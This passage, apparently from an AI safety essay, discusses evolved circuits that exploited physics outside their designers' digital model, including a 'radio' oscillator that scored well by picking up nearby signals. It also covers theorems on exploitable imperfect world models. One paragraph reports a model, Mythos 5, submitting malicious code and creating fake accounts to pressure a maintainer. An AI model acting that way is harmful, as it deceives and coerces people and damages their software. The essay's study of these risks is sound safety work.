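Even with a good detector, people would have to review the plans it flags. Suppose the vault's AI considers 10,000 plans, one of which is a disguised theft, and the detector catches the theft but also flags 2% of the harmless plans. A reviewer then has to find the theft among about 200 false alarms, including the nanobot defence. Unless the reporter is honest, the reviewer would have only the footage to judge by.

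## Evolved circuits that worked through physics outside the digital design

The vault thief is hypothetical, but real searches have found options that their designers' model could not describe. The clearest cases date from the 1990s and early 2000s, when a few engineers used *evolutionary search* to design electronic circuits. The method starts with random designs, then repeatedly tests them and makes altered copies of the best ones. The engineers tested every design on real hardware and scored it only on what it did.

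### Telling two tones apart without a clock

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson describes a search for a circuit that tells two tones apart. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit one can rewrite from a computer. The chip is a grid of cells, each of which computes a simple logical function such as AND and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. The circuit received a square wave of 1 or 10 kHz and was supposed to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

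The task is easy with a clock or a capacitor to time the wave. Thompson allowed neither and used only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat, and many people thought the task would be impossible under these limits.

A string of 1,800 bits determined what the 100 cells did and how they were connected. Each generation had 50 strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage over time. The score was

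score = (1/10) × |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀|

where S₁ and S₁₀ are the summed readings for the two tones and k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal constants. Thompson had to adjust the constants because the voltage readings depended slightly on frequency. With equal constants, circuits that merely copied the input to the output earned a few points, and the search never got past them.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. The best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, except for rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and roughly 250,000 tests.

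### Cells that matter without a connection

To find which cells the final circuit needed, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as possible at 0 or 1 without harming its performance. That left 32 cells. Some of them had no path to the output through any wire or logical function, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. One mattered a great deal although none of its neighbours used the result of its function. Thompson suggests that such cells affected nearby cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

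The human's model is digital logic, in which every cell outputs 0 or 1. The search had no model of the chip, so the physics of the silicon has to take the place of the AI's model. The state map τ rounds each voltage to 0 or 1. For some changes to the finished circuit, the table compares the effect digital logic predicts with the actual effect.

| Change | Counterpart in digital logic | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
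|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the function of the important unconnected cell | Fix the same function | None | Much worse performance |
| Warm the chip from 31.2 to 43.0 °C | ∅ | None | Brief drops to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone |
| Cool it to 23.5 °C | ∅ | None | Brief jumps to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone |
| Move the circuit to another part of the chip | The same circuit elsewhere | None | Score about 7% lower |

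All four changes have counterparts, and the consistency condition fails for all of them. The evolved design also has a counterpart, since any string of 1,800 bits specifies a logic circuit, but the physical effect that makes the design work has none. While the input is high, the logic settles within about 20 nanoseconds and then stops changing. Within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the circuit responds differently depending on how long the input was high. The digital description is the same after a long pulse as after a short one, so the difference must lie in something that τ leaves out. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, mention stray capacitance, the unintended ability of parts of a circuit to store charge, as a possible explanation.

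Digital logic describes a chip correctly only if designers follow certain rules, such as letting feedback loops act only when a clock ticks. The rules work like a list of allowed interventions. Thompson deliberately dropped them so the search could use whatever the silicon could do, and the digital model predictably failed. But some designs the rules exclude were very good. Thompson argues that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon for the same job.

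### What the tone score missed

To value this design by action, an evaluator would simulate its logic and score the predicted output. The circuit would have been rejected, because simulations never reproduced its success. Thompson valued designs by outcome and gave the circuit a nearly perfect score, which was accurate for the chip and temperatures used in the test.

The score measured the circuit's behavior only under the conditions used in testing. The chip's temperature had varied by about 10 °C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly within that range but not outside it. Its score also fell after it was moved to another part of the chip, because no test had used that part. Another circuit in the final population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

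Thompson planned to score each design on about ten chips held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Designs that relied on a fragile physical effect would score badly, so nobody would have to identify the effect and add it to the human's model as a variable. The method tests only conditions that somebody thinks to vary, and Thompson acknowledged that it could not cover every combination.

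### An oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell report an experiment in which the score missed something more basic. The aim was to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, at 25 kHz. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and had no capacitors. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

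Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded strong output even when it was only noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency kept changing. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

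As with Bob's "Paris", the same result can come about in two ways, because a circuit can either generate a signal or pick one up. The readings were real, so the state map was not wrong about them. But the experimenters wanted a circuit that generated its own signal, and the score measured only the signal, not its source.

Even some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings, and stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a path to ground and stopped working without it. A simulated circuit worked once the experimenters added the oscilloscope as a resistance. But one of the oscillators did not oscillate in simulation, even when they included all the stray capacitance they expected.

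### Options nobody considered and options the model cannot express

An option can surprise people because it is *unconsidered* or because it is *inexpressible*. If it is unconsidered, the human's model can describe it and correctly predict its effects, but nobody has worked them out, so more computing time would reveal it. If it is inexpressible, the model has no description of the option or of the effect that makes it work, so revealing it requires a different model.

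Whether an option is inexpressible or merely unconsidered depends on what we count as the human's model. The circuit diagram for the oscillator has no variable for a computer across the room, so the radio was inexpressible in it. But electrical engineers know what a radio is, so the option was only unconsidered relative to everything the experimenters knew. Neither experiment found an option beyond human understanding. The tone detector is a harder case because its timing is still not fully explained, but engineers already use the term "stray capacitance".

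This affects the choice of remedy, because an AI that checks its plans against a written model will miss anything the model omits, even things familiar to people. If the AI asks a person instead, it can say "this circuit is picking up a signal from that computer", and the person will see the problem at once.

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a simulation to produce a sensor like the radio, because the programmer has to specify how each feature of the surroundings affects the circuit and includes only features that seem relevant. Similarly, a search inside the human's model can find options the human hasn't considered, but only if the model can express them. The argument is weaker for an AI that plans with its own, more detailed model. Its plans are limited to what that model contains, but this may include much that the human's model leaves out.

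The worst options may be ones that people can describe in ordinary words. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in one of its tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model can describe such actions in ordinary words too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

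### A theorem about planning with an imperfect model

A designer could try to avoid inexpressible options by making the AI plan entirely inside the human's model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this kind of planning has a problem of its own. The paper compares two models, T and T′, of how actions change the state of the world. Both have the same finite sets of states and actions, the same starting conditions and the same rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. A *policy* π gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and J_T(π) is the total reward that T predicts for it. The models are *exploitable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite ways:

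J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The theorem applies when the available policies include at least one policy together with every policy close enough to it. The two models are then exploitable unless they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof uses the fact that predicted reward varies smoothly with the probabilities in the policy. If some small change to a policy raises the reward under T and lowers it under T′, the two models rank the policies just before and just after the change in opposite orders. If no such change exists, whatever improves a policy under one model also improves it under the other. The harder part of the proof shows that the models must then rank all policies identically. The theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so a designer cannot avoid this result by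 considering only good policies.

So if the human's model ranks any policies incorrectly, it ranks some pair in reverse order. The same is true of the AI's own model, so valuing by outcome has the same problem. But the theorem does not imply that the planner will choose a bad policy. The reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, and the two models may still agree on which policy is best. The theorem also does not apply to a finite list of policies, and the paper leaves open when such a list is safe.

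The theorem also does not directly apply to unmapped actions, because it assumes that both models have the same actions. If anything, it shows that an AI that refused every unmapped action could still rank the remaining policies wrongly.

A second theorem limits how large a reversal can be. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any result of a single action. Take a reversal to be serious if each model prefers its own choice by more than one point of total reward. No reversal is serious as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

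H = 1 + 1/√δ

With δ at 1%, the guarantee covers 11 steps, and with δ at 0.01% it covers 101. Treating unmapped actions as inaction can raise δ to its maximum of 1, where the guarantee covers only two steps. This happens in the tar example because, after the AI deposits tar, the human's model gives a non-smoker a 100% chance of staying healthy, while the AI's model gives a 100% chance of cancer.

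### What the experiments imply for present AI systems

The evolved circuits support one premise of the danger argument, that options exist outside the human's model. They also show that a search can find such options without understanding them. Neither search represented capacitance or radio, and each just kept the designs that scored well. We can therefore expect an AI to use effects its designers left out of their model, even if it isn't deceptive and doesn't plan.

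These circuits are much weaker evidence about how often this happens or how much harm it does. Bird and Layzell do not give the number of radios, and people remember these circuits because they were so odd. Neither experiment hurt anyone, and the harm was limited to a circuit that failed in a warm room or one that didn't do its job.

Thompson also had unusually favourable conditions. He could run 250,000 tests on a real chip because each took five seconds and failures did no harm. An AI managing a hospital or a power grid can't experiment like that and would have to predict most effects from its own model, though a good enough model would let it find such effects with far fewer trials. Many current AI agents also act mainly by writing text and code, which people can at least read. The old experiments are most relevant to systems, such as robots, that control physical equipment directly and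 learn from measured results.

The tone detector worked on the chip and failed in simulation. Robots trained in simulation are known for the opposite problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that their controllers routinely exploit differences between the simulation and real physics, and so perform well only in the simulation. Valuing by action would wrongly reject the detector and wrongly approve the robot's controller. Measuring the outcome on real equipment avoids both mistakes, but only after someone has carried out the action, which is too late if the action is dangerous.
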